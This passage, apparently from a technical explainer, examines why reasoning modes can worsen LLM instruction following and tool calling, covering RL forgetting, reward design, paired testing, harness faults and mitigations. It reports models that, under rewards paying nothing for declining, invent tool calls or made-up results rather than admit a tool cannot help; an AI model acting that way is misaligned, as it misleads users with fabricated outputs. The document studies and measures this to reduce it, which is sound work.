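They compared the model before and after training with a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA). At each layer, a model represents an input as a long list of numbers. Put the original model's lists for a set of inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$, and the trained model's lists for the same inputs in $Y$. Then $K = XX^T$ records how similar the original model's representations of each pair of inputs are, and $L = YY^T$ does the same for the trained model. CKA compares the two patterns:

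$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how closely the two patterns agree after their averages are removed. CKA is 1 if the patterns match and 0 if they are unrelated. It falls, for instance, if the original model represents a restaurant request and a hotel request similarly but the trained model doesn't.

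CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on the tool requests. Yin and colleagues describe this drop as a collapse of the tool representations.

"Collapse" is too strong a word for the measured change in representation. The comparison involves only two kinds of input, so questions about history or cooking might have shifted just as much as tool requests. The change isn't necessarily damage either, since a model that had learned to decline impossible requests would probably represent them differently too.

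Yin and colleagues' appendix gives another reason for caution. They applied the same measure to the model they had trained on tool tasks, which hallucinated 90.2% of the time when no tool was available. In the early layers, CKA fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 for both tool tasks and mathematics, with a modest gap between them. Severe hallucination can therefore occur without the model's representations of tool inputs changing much more than those of other inputs. The comparison isn't exact, because these inputs resembled the training tasks rather than the benchmark's impossible requests.

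The researchers also looked for internal signs of hallucination in the model trained with reinforcement learning. They collected its activity during correct and hallucinated responses to the same requests, then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to tell the two apart. They scored the probe by its accuracy minus 0.5, the accuracy of random guessing. From layer 20 onward, the score exceeded 0.14 in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Scores averaged only 0.02 for the outputs of individual attention components and 0.04 for those of MLP components.

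A score of 0.14 means about 64% accuracy, so the probe still misclassifies more than a third of responses. Even 64% may be less impressive than it sounds, because 50% is the right baseline only if both kinds of response are equally common. If 60% of responses were hallucinated, a classifier that labeled every response "hallucinated" would be 60% accurate.

Activity that predicts an error doesn't necessarily cause it. On a synthetic reasoning task, *ChainSearch* (2026) found patterns of activity associated with correct reasoning and pushed the model toward them, a technique called steering. In one test on 256 problems, steering all 22 attention heads fixed three answers and broke seven. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't give a complete causal account. To test the drift explanation, they would need to restore the original representations and see whether the model stopped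 hallucinating.

### Does reinforcement learning make models forget?

Supervised training on another model's solutions causes clear losses in instruction following, and forgetting is a natural explanation. Reinforcement learning usually does less harm, but it can make a model forget too.

DeepSeek-R1's training formula helps explain how a model can lose a skill it has learned. The formula compares each of 16 responses to a problem with the group's average, so when all 16 are correct, the problem contributes no reward signal. Updates from other problems still change the shared weights, which can make the model worse at the solved problem. The reward doesn't correct this until training returns to that problem and samples a wrong response.

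In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses while training Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. They returned to problems on which every sampled response had been correct and sampled new responses. At least one new response was wrong in 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%).

Chance could produce much of that figure. The study usually used eight responses per problem, and a model with a constant 97% chance of success on each would get at least one wrong in 22% of reviews. A comparison by Qin and colleagues is more convincing. They started from one checkpoint and had the model review the same solved problems either immediately or after a delay. The longer the delay, up to 40 training steps, the further the model fell behind the one that reviewed them immediately.

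Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated one cause of forgetting. As a model improves, the problems that provide a reward signal change, and so do the solutions it produces. To test whether this change does harm, they saved successful solutions from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised training. They trained one version of each model on the solutions in their original order and another on the same solutions in shuffled order.

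They measured forgetting as the gap between a model's best success rate on each problem during training and its final rate. Ordered training led to more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject, and to lower final accuracy in four. On programming tasks, Llama-3.2-3B started at about 24%. With ordered training, its best rates on individual problems averaged 41.8 points above that, but it lost 12.4 of those points and finished at 53.2%. With shuffled training, its best rates averaged 37.5 points above the starting rate, but it lost only 4.3 points and finished at 57.0%. The data and settings were the same, so the order must have caused the difference.

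Losses can also spread to tasks outside the training set. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning rewards alone. Its performance on a visual perception task fell by 7%, and it was behind the original model after about 100 training steps. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Phan and colleagues point out that the penalty applies only to responses to the training problems. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on mathematics while changing elsewhere. The training objective Yin and colleagues describe includes such a penalty, and tool hallucination still rose.

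These three studies measured reasoning, programming and perception, so they show how forgetting can happen but not that it causes models to break constraints or make bad tool calls. Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning protects existing abilities fairly well. *VerIF* (2025) rewarded models for meeting constraints and found no general loss on tests of mathematics, language understanding and other skills. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, as its title indicates.

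General forgetting also explains the tool hallucination results poorly. Yin and colleagues' tool training made tool hallucination far more common, but it hardly lowered the model's IFEval score and lowered its ComplexBench score by only 1.4 points.

### What does the reward pay for?

Reward design offers a better explanation for such a selective loss. Suppose training pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an honest "I can't do this". If the model's chance of success is $p$, then

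$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward for trying}] = p, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{reward for declining}] = 0$$

Trying is never worse than declining, however small $p$ is. If declining earned a reward of 0.2, it would be better whenever $p$ was below 0.2.

By contrast, if the reward ignores commas, a correct solution earns 1 with or without them, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to obey or break a comma ban. If the reward-design hypothesis is right, reinforcement learning on solvable problems should therefore damage abstention more than obedience to formatting rules. That matches Yin and colleagues' results and is consistent with Huan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on mathematics left IFEval scores intact. Training could still weaken obedience to some formatting rules, such as a word limit that leaves too little room to solve the problem.

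Yin and colleagues' training without thinking counts against this explanation, since it used the same reward but raised hallucination with an irrelevant tool by only about 9 points. The reward alone evidently doesn't determine the result, although a model that learned the task less well may also have picked up less of whatever the reward encourages.

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to change only what earns points and keep the starting model, the problems and the thinking the same. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an experiment close to this. The model had to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. A true theorem has no counterexample, so the right response is to decline to give one, much as an agent should decline to call a tool when none fits.

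Supervised training on counterexamples alone raised the model's score on MATH-500, a general mathematics test, from 13% to 55%, but reduced its recognition of true theorems from 27% to zero. Reinforcement learning then raised that recognition to 66%, although the training data still contained no true theorems. Two versions of the reward, applied to the same data and starting model, gave results 33 points apart. The paper attributes the recovery to how the reward treated abstention. This is strong evidence that rewards can remove or restore a model's willingness to decline, although it comes from theorem work, not tool use.

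In one of Fu and colleagues' four models, a small reward for putting the thinking inside its markers prevented most of the loss in instruction following that reinforcement learning otherwise caused on MathIF.

One way to run the missing test would be to repeat Yin and colleagues' GSM8K experiment on the same problems, but with a reward of 0.2 for declining to answer. If the model learned mathematics equally well without hallucinating more tools, the original reward would be the likely cause. If it still hallucinated more tools, there would be much stronger evidence that reasoning itself is the cause.

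### Intervention and correlation

Experiments give the most direct support for two causes, reward design and forgetting. Changing the reward changed how often a model declined, and changing only the order of the training data changed how much a model forgot. For instruction following, the closest evidence comes from Huan and colleagues, who found that imitation lowered the IFEval score while reinforcement learning on the same problems didn't, although the learning rates also differed.

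Interventions show that attention affects compliance, but the evidence that thinking lowers attention, and that this leads to broken constraints, is only correlational. So is the evidence on trace relevance, representation drift and probes. Activation patching is an intervention, but without a control for patches that change nothing, it adds little support to any of these explanations.

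## How do agent builders test for the regression?

The most reliable test is to run the same requests through the same harness with thinking on and off, then count how many results improve and how many get worse. Before blaming the model for worse results, builders need to rule out faults in the harness, because several common ones affect only the runs with thinking on.

### A paired test, step by step

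1. Take a few hundred requests from the product's own traffic, along with the tools that were available for each. Add some requests that no tool can serve, and some that leave out a detail the call needs, such as a date.
2. Fix the prompts, tool descriptions, harness version, host, sampling settings and token limit. Change only the thinking setting or, in a separate test, only the model.
3. Run every request at least three times in each condition. Alternate between the conditions, so that a change at the host affects both.
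4. Save the raw text of every response as well as the parser's output.
5. Score each kind of error separately.
6. Pair the results for each request, count the flips in each direction, and read the responses that flipped.

Builders can't compare some models with reasoning on and off. According to Moonshot AI's documentation, Kimi K3.1 Pro always reasons, so builders can only compare its low, high and maximum effort settings.

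The tool format in step 2 is easy to overlook. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures. In the BFCL results it cites, models using a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 78 times on average in one category, compared with 21 times when the prompt described the tools. If a harness changes the tool format whenever it turns thinking on, the format alone could produce a difference that large.

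For step 5, each score needs its own set of requests:

| Score | Which responses to count | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Missed call | The request needs a tool | There is no call |
| Function choice | The request needs a tool and the model made a call | The call names the wrong function, or one that isn't on the list |
| Arguments | The call names the right function | A value is wrong or missing |
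| Format | All responses | The parser can't read the call, or thinking appears in the answer |
| Over-calling | No tool fits the request | There is a call |
| Invented result | No tool fits the request | The answer contains a made-up result |
| Constraints | The prompt sets a constraint | The answer breaks it (one score per type of constraint) |

Scoring arguments over all requests would be misleading, because a model that chooses the right function more often also has more chances to get the arguments wrong, as Qi's 1.5B model did. Invented results need a separate score because a model can stop calling a nonexistent tool and make up the answer instead. Tests of longer tasks also need to count the calls an agent repeats and the necessary calls it never makes.

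With seven scores, some will look worse by chance. If thinking had no effect and the scores were independent, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm about 30% of the time. It helps to decide beforehand which score matters most, and to retest any surprising change in the others on new requests.

Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*. Their agents called software that classifies one welding cycle at a time to answer questions such as which of eight cycles had the most worn tool. A program calculated the correct answers using the same software, so a wrong answer had to come from how the agent used its tools. In each comparison, the researchers changed only the model, the prompt's wording or the thinking setting, and they ran each task three times.

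They also replayed the failed runs to see why the agents failed, which a pass rate doesn't show. Of the 72 audited attempts, 15 failed, for several reasons. Some agents never checked the cycle that decided the answer. Others loaded all eight cycles at once, although the tools read only the last one loaded, and then named the first cycle on the list. Still others invented arguments for a tool that takes none, received errors and answered anyway.

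Turning on thinking did not improve the results of Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, but both had already passed all 18 attempts without it, so the test could only have shown a decline for these models.

### A worked example

Senthil Kumar's results for Qwen3-1.7B on IFEval, where accuracy was 3.5 points lower with thinking on, can serve as an example. Pairing the results for the 541 prompts gives:

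| | Thinking on: pass | Thinking on: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off: pass | 274 | 64 | 338 |
| Thinking off: fail | 45 | 158 | 203 |
| Total | 319 | 222 | 541 |

McNemar's test uses only the 109 prompts that flipped. If thinking made no difference overall, about as many should flip one way as the other. With $b$ passes lost and $c$ gained, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(64-45)^2}{64+45} = \frac{361}{109} \approx 3.3$$

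This gives a p-value of about 0.07, so a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The formula is an approximation; an exact calculation gives 8% and is better when there are fewer than about 25 flips.

From the two averages alone, we know only that the model passed 19 fewer prompts with thinking on. If it had lost 19 and gained none, that would be overwhelming evidence of a small loss, because it would happen by chance only about four times in a million. The actual 64 losses and 45 gains produce the same averages but are much weaker evidence. Ignoring the pairing, as if the averages came from different sets of prompts, would also waste information and give a p-value of 0.24.

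The flips are also more useful for fixing the product. A builder can read the 64 lost responses to see whether they used commas despite a ban, which might not matter, or were written in the wrong language, which probably would. For this reason, Senthil Kumar recommends that builders check each type of constraint on their own tasks.

The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 0.3, so a p-value above 0.05 doesn't mean that thinking is safe. With flips this common, a test would need about 1,300 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3.5 points. On 50 tasks, the size of tau-bench's airline set, at least six results have to flip, all in the same direction, before the exact p-value drops below 0.05, so one run per condition can't establish a loss smaller than 12 points.

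Repeated runs help because an agent's results on long tasks vary even when nothing changes. But three runs of 541 prompts don't amount to 1,623 independent prompts. Builders should calculate each prompt's pass rate in both conditions, average the differences, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. The runs should also use the product's own sampling settings. Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, so repeating the runs with other random seeds changed the Qwen3 differences by at most 0.55 points. That small change is weak evidence of how much the results would vary under normal sampling.

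An average can also hide a change in consistency. Anthropic explains that tau-bench's main measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at a task. An agent that passes the same nine tasks out of ten every time has the same average as one that passes every task 90% of the time, but the first has a pass^3 of 90% and the second 73%. If thinking turned the first kind of agent into the second, the average pass rate wouldn't change, but customers would notice occasional failures on tasks that used to succeed every time.

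### When the harness discards the thinking

After each tool call, some harnesses send back only the call and its result, omitting the reasoning that led to the call. With thinking off, there is no reasoning to omit, so this fault lowers only the thinking-on score, just as a real regression would.

MiniMax (2025) found that many users of its M2 model were mistakenly discarding the model's earlier thinking, and measured the effect. Scores fell from 87 to 64 on Tau², a successor to tau-bench, and from 44.0 to 31.4 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. They fell by 7.8 points on GAIA, 6.0 on xBench and 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real code. Coding may be less affected because an agent can reread the files to see where it left off.

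MiniMax reports these figures for its own model and doesn't say how many runs they come from. It also gives no scores with thinking off, so a builder can't tell from these figures how misleading the fault can be. If M2 scored 75 on Tau² without thinking, for example, a correct harness would show that thinking raises the score by 12 points, while the faulty one would show that it lowers the score by 11.

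MiniMax blames the widely used Chat Completions interface, which OpenAI designed and many other companies copied, because it has no standard way to send thinking back. Developers' rules for doing so also differ:

- OpenAI's documentation, as a developer quotes it in the forum thread *Responses API Context Management*, requires all reasoning items between the last user message and the function call. Older ones can go. In example code from OpenAI (2025), the harness returns the tool's output with the ID of the previous response, so it doesn't have to resend the earlier items itself.
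- Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* tells developers to return the thinking blocks complete and unmodified with each tool result, and to keep the same thinking settings until the tool loop ends.
- Moonshot AI requires the whole assistant message, including its thinking, in later turns as well as within a tool loop.

A harness that follows OpenAI's rule and drops older thinking would therefore break Moonshot's rule. Some interfaces detect such mistakes. Xiaomi's *[Important Notice] Passing Back reasoning_content in Multi-Turn Conversations for Agent Products* warns that its API returns an error if an earlier message with a tool call is missing its thinking.

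For some accounts and models, Anthropic's API rejects a request if the harness has changed anything before an earlier thinking block, such as the system prompt or the list of tools. This error is inconvenient, but it is safer than losing the thinking silently. The quickest fix is to drop the affected blocks, but then the model no longer sees that thinking and the developer gets no error. To check for this problem, a builder can log the second request in a tool loop and look for the thinking, possibly encrypted, from the first response.

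### Templates, parsers and token limits

A chat template turns the conversation and the tool descriptions into the exact text a model reads. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. On 4,000 requests, the model produced 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

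There were three faults:

- vLLM left out a setting that adds the marker opening the assistant's turn. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation in plain text instead of making a call.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray text.
- The parser expected call labels like `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser crashed and discarded a call that was otherwise valid.

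The engineer found the first fault by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level interface, which made most of the failures disappear. After the fixes, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, with no change to the model's weights.

Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that were not in the current request, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents these by restricting the model to the listed tools as it generates a call, but vLLM did not. A builder who tested the model on Moonshot's service and then moved it to vLLM could therefore see tool hallucination that the service had been preventing.

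This version of Kimi K2 was not a reasoning model, so thinking did not cause the failures. With reasoning models, however, a parser can also lose calls in the thinking. If the model writes its call before the marker that closes the thinking, or omits that marker, the harness may remove the call along with the thinking and record a missed call. Searching the raw text for function names will find such cases. The builder then has to decide whether the text was an attempted call or part of a plan, since a harness shouldn't execute every call that appears in a model's thinking.

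Token limits can also cut off tool calls. In Moonshot AI's API, the thinking and the response share one limit, which the company recommends setting to at least 16,000 tokens. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens, the thinking takes 950 and the call needs 80. The call will be cut off after 50 tokens, but it would fit with thinking off. The API marks these responses with the finish reason "length", so they are easy to count. If raising the limit eliminates them, the model's choice of tool was not the problem.

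The opposite mistake is to compare two conditions when neither includes any thinking. Anthropic notes that the setting that forces a tool call makes its models skip thinking and start the response with the call. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, don't accept the setting and return an error instead. Kapoor and colleagues found that LiteLLM, a library that connects harnesses to many models, did not support GPT-5's reasoning at first. They also report that several agents broke when OpenAI removed one setting from o3 and o4-mini. Counting thinking tokens in both conditions shows whether the model thought when it was supposed to.

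### Checking the host

Many companies host the same open-weight models, and results can differ between hosts. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced the model behind a name without notice. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other hosts, could also serve versions of a model with different numerical precision under one name. A paired test should therefore use one fixed host.

Moonshot AI began testing hosts after users reported unreliable tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to a host and compares the responses with those from the company's official API. The first score measures whether the two make calls on the same requests. If both make a call on $TP$ requests, only the host does on $FP$, and only the official API does on $FN$, then

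$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

The second score, schema accuracy, is the share of responses with tool calls that match the format in the tool's description. These are some of the results for Kimi K2 Thinking from November 2025:

| Host | Responses with calls | Schema accuracy (%) | $F_1$ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,958 | 100.0 | – |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100.0 | 73 or more |
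| vLLM | 2,128 | 87.2 | 73 or more |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.6 | 73 or more |
| NovitaAI | 1,778 | 96.5 | 72.2 |
| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.0 | 68.1 |

Chutes produced tool calls on nearly twice as many requests as the official API. A builder who switched to Chutes could easily have mistaken this for over-calling by the model.

The pass mark is only 73% because repeated runs of the official API often differ on when to call a tool. When Moonshot ran it several times, the average $F_1$ was 76%. If each run makes about 1,958 calls, the decision to call a tool changes between runs on roughly 940 of the 4,000 requests, or 23%, with no change in the model or the host. For an older Kimi K2 model without thinking, the same calculation gives about 10%. Moonshot tested that model at a lower temperature, which makes sampling less random, so thinking may not be the reason for the difference. A builder who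 ran each request only once would see many changes in tool calling that had nothing to do with the setting under test.

Neither score measures whether the model chose the right function or the right values. The call for Berlin's temperature with latitude and longitude swapped would pass both. Schema accuracy also depends on whether the host enforces the format during generation, so a host could run a damaged copy of the model and still score 100% on it. Because the official API is the reference, a host that makes the same unnecessary calls as the API gets full credit.

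*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of checks that Moonshot AI later released with Kimi K2.6. The set keeps the tool-call test and adds a check of sampling settings, two image tests, a mathematics test with long outputs and a coding-agent test. Moonshot had found that wrong sampling settings caused many of the poor scores users reported. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The coding test, which is closest to real agent work, isn't public.

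The tool-call comparison may soon be harder to repeat. TrustList's *Moonshot to retire its Kimi K2 API models* reports that Moonshot plans to withdraw these models from its API at the end of December 2026. Builders could still use the saved official responses in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a public version of the test, but they could no longer rerun the test on the official service to measure its normal variation.

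### Public tests of multi-turn tool use

Public benchmarks can help a builder choose between models before writing a test set. Multi-turn tests are now more useful for this than single-call tests. Albayaydh and colleagues report that leading models choose single functions well on BFCL but do much worse when they have to keep track of earlier turns or decide whether to call a tool.

BFCL, now in its fourth version, helps locate the turn where an agent went wrong. Its scorer skips turns where the agent should ask for missing information, so builders have to score those separately. Albayaydh and colleagues cite evidence that models tend to make up missing values instead of asking for them.

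Tau-bench scores an attempt by the final state of the database, so it catches a wrong refund or cancellation but can miss false information that the agent gave along the way. The simulated customer's replies in tau-bench and Tau² also vary between runs, so builders need to use the same customer model and run several attempts per task in both conditions. They also need to check the agent software. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard their results from one tau-bench agent after its logs revealed a data leak.

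The office test by Barres and colleagues comes closer to giving builders the separate scores they need, because it checks required and forbidden actions separately, but its 100 tasks are too few to detect small losses. Yin and colleagues' benchmark is a more direct test of how models handle requests that no tool can serve. A builder should pair it with requests that do need a tool, as Ke and colleagues did, because a model that declined every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

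## What can builders do without retraining the model?

Builders can prevent or repair many of these failures, but most remedies have drawbacks. If a prompt to reason step by step causes the degradation, removing that prompt usually works about as well as anything more elaborate. Software checks on tool calls need few resources and catch every invented function, but they miss plausible wrong values. Warnings in the prompt hardly changed the behavior of a model that had learned in training to call tools regardless.

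### Choosing when to reason

Reasoning fixes some responses and breaks others, so ideally a model would reason only where it helps. Li and colleagues tested two ways of choosing when to reason. In self-selective reasoning, the model reads the instruction and answers "YES" or "NO" to whether reasoning would help. In classifier-selective reasoning, a second model makes that choice. They also tested two remedies that keep the reasoning. One adds worked examples to the prompt. In the other, self-reflection, the model reviews its first answer and revises it if it finds a broken constraint.

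The table gives the percentage of IFEval constraints met:

| Model | Direct answer | Always reason | Worked examples | Self-reflection | Model chooses | Classifier chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
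| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |

The classifier recovered about two-thirds of Llama-3-8B's loss, raising its score from 59.0% to 69.7%, still 5.5 points below its score with no reasoning. Overall, 10 of the 13 models did worse with the classifier than with direct answers, usually by one or two points. On ComplexBench, both ways of choosing whether to reason brought the Claude and Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 to within a point of their direct-answer scores. A builder could get nearly all of this benefit by deleting the prompt to reason. The classifier is more attractive for a model like Qwen2.5-7B, where it beat both always reasoning and never reasoning.

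Letting the model choose worked less well on IFEval because models chose to reason too often. Three of the Llama models scored the same as when they always reasoned, which suggests that they answered "YES" almost every time.

The worked examples made the Llama models perform much worse. This may be because the prompt template puts the examples after the user's instruction, where a model could easily respond to the last example instead of the instruction.

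### What data a classifier needs

To train each classifier, Li and colleagues ran the target model on every instruction with and without reasoning and scored both responses. They labeled an instruction 1 if reasoning gave the better score and 0 otherwise. They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on half of the benchmark to predict the label and tested it on the other half. A builder who has run a paired test with thinking on and off already has this kind of data.

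Requests where reasoning helps may be rare. In Senthil Kumar's tests, thinking fixed 5% to 8% of IFEval prompts for the Qwen3 models. At that rate, half of IFEval contains only 12 to 22 prompts where reasoning helps, and a classifier that always predicted it wouldn't help would be right more than 90% of the time. The validation accuracies of 75% to 92% that Li and colleagues report could therefore reflect very little learning.

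The training and test prompts also came from the same benchmark, so the results don't measure how well a classifier would work on a product's own traffic. Each model needs its own classifier, and a new model version requires new labels.

A simpler option is to turn thinking on or off according to the type of constraint, on for word counts and off for comma bans. Senthil Kumar's results make this plausible for Qwen3 and Hunyuan, but a builder would need to test it, especially on requests that contain both types.

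### When the model sets its own effort

These methods assume that a builder can turn reasoning off, and some of the strongest current models don't allow it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models always think, and they decide for themselves when and how much. Anthropic's *Migration guide* and AWS's *Adaptive thinking* give the rules for some older Claude models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives those for the GPT-6 family:

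| Model | Can a builder turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No, the lowest setting is "low" |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes, with the setting "none" |

For models that always think, the nearest equivalent to selective reasoning is varying the effort. OpenAI lets a harness raise it for a difficult step and lower it for routine follow-ups within one conversation, without losing the discount for text the model has already processed. Neither company reports how these settings affect constraint-following or tool choice. On long tasks, higher effort has more often helped than hurt, so lower effort is not necessarily safer.

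Prompting is a poor way to control effort in the newest models. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without thinking first. In Anthropic's tests, such instructions didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above, and the company advises developers to delete them and lower the effort setting instead.

Switching models can change the effort level even if the code stays the same. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default and Fable 5.2 at high, so a request that doesn't specify a level will run at higher effort after a switch from Opus to Fable. It may need a higher token limit. Anthropic recommends testing the effort levels again after each migration.

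OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept function calls through Chat Completions only when reasoning effort is "none". A builder who wants both reasoning and tools has to move to the Responses interface, so a comparison of results before and after turning reasoning on may also reflect the change of interface.

### Reviewing the answer

Self-reflection was the best of the four methods on IFEval for about half of the models that Li and colleagues tested. It also raised several models above their direct-answer scores, which the selective methods mostly did not do. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 85.2% to 88.3%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 63.6% to 74.3%.

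The review prompt includes the instruction, the earlier reasoning and the draft answer. The model must check every constraint, state whether the draft meets them all, and then repeat or correct the draft. This suits a constraint like "no commas", which is easy to check in a finished answer.

The second pass helps only if the model is capable and the instruction is fairly simple. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 40.7% to 34.9%, so its revisions broke more constraints than they fixed. On ComplexBench, self-reflection made 10 of 14 models worse, including DeepSeek-V3, which fell from 71.1% to 65.2%.

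Every request needs a second model call, which roughly doubles the cost. Li and colleagues didn't test a review of direct answers, so the gain may come from the second attempt rather than from correcting faults in the reasoning. If so, answering directly and then reviewing the answer could work even better.

### Repeating the constraint

A simpler method is to repeat the constraint just before the model answers. Fu and colleagues did this on MathIF. When a model was about to stop reasoning, they added "Wait" followed by the original constraint, then let it continue.

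| Model | All constraints met (%) | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.81 → 59.29 | 70.00 → 63.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.14 → 21.66 | 31.67 → 22.38 |

For Qwen3-32B, 65 more of the 420 responses met every constraint, but 26 fewer had the right answer. Fu and colleagues don't report how many responses did both, so we can't tell whether the change is worthwhile. If meeting the constraints and answering correctly were independent, the share of responses that did both would rise from about 31% to 38% for Qwen3-32B and fall from 5.4% to 4.8% for the smaller model. A third model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, gained less than one point in soft accuracy, while the share of problems it solved fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

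Some of the lost accuracy may come from the word "Wait", which encourages a model to reconsider a correct answer. Running the model with the constraint but without "Wait" would separate the two effects and might preserve the benefit with less loss of accuracy.

The method requires control over the text the model generates, which is easy with open weights but often impossible with a hosted model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, rejects requests where the developer has written the start of its reply. In a tool loop, a harness could instead add a reminder after the latest tool result. Fu and colleagues didn't test this reminder. In Qi's experiment, repeating the format instruction made tool calls worse after long reasoning.

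### Naming the function first

Because brief reasoning mainly helped with the choice of function, Qi wrote a template that makes the model name one before it does anything else:

```
Step 1 -- Identify:
Function: [function_name]
Key args: [arg=value, ...]
JSON: ...
```

The prompt stops after "Function:", so the model has to write a function name next. For the Berlin weather request, it would write `weather.get_by_coordinates_date`, then the latitude, longitude and date, and then the JSON call. The step takes at most 30 tokens.

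Qi compared this template with free reasoning and with a form of constrained decoding, on the same 200 BFCL items. The figures are percentages of correct calls:

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| Free reasoning, 16 tokens | 71.5 | 84.5 |
| Free reasoning, 32 tokens | 64.0 | 82.5 |
| Function named first | 64.0 | 83.0 |
| Free reasoning, 32 tokens, then constrained name | 62.5 | 63.5 |

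With the template, neither model called an invented function. The improvement is small, because after 32 tokens of free reasoning the 1.5B model had invented one on only 2.5% of items, and the 7B model on fewer than 1%. The template also doesn't guarantee a valid function name. The 7B model still wrote an invalid name in the first step on 1.5% of items, although it corrected the name in the final call. The true rate of invented calls could still be as high as 1.5%, even with none in 200 attempts.

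Accuracy was the same as with 32 tokens of free reasoning, and lower than with 16. The template's main advantage is that a builder doesn't have to search for the best reasoning length. It is untested on models with reasoning training and on requests that no tool can serve. It could do harm on such requests, since a prompt ending in "Function:" gives the model no obvious way to decline.

### What constrained decoding can guarantee

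At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Constrained decoding rules out the tokens that would break a required format, and the model chooses from the rest. If the format allows only three function names, the model can't write any other name.

Qi constrained only the name, using the most probable one on the list:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\max_{f \in F} \sum_i \log p(f_i \mid \text{context}, f_{<i})$$

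Here $F$ is the set of available functions and $f_i$ is the $i$-th token of a function name. The software then inserted the chosen name into the JSON, and the model wrote the arguments.

The 7B model scored 63.5% with this method and 83.0% with the template. It scored 82.5% with free reasoning and no constraint, so the constraint itself must have caused the drop. This looks like a strong case against constrained decoding. The model picked the right function on every item, and all of the failures were in the arguments.

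A model computes the same thing from the same tokens, whoever wrote them, so Qi's explanation that the model handles an inserted name differently from one it generated can't be right if the tokens are identical. A likelier cause is that the inserted text was split into different tokens from the ones the model would have chosen, for instance where a closing quotation mark normally joins with the comma after it. The result is a reason to be careful when inserting text by hand, but it is weak evidence about systems that enforce the format of the whole call.

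A full system can guarantee that a call parses, names a listed function, and has every required argument in the right type, but not that the function or the values are correct. Under the constraint and without any reasoning, Qi's 1.5B model still chose the wrong function from those available on 24.5% of items.

A format constraint can even cause over-calling. If the format requires a call and the only tool recalibrates a vehicle's sensors, the model will respond to a request for a new route with a well-formed call to recalibrate the sensors. The format therefore also has to allow an ordinary reply.

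Providers offer this under names such as strict tool use, but not to every customer. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic doesn't provide it to organizations that manage their own encryption keys, and tells them to validate the output in code.

### Warnings in the prompt

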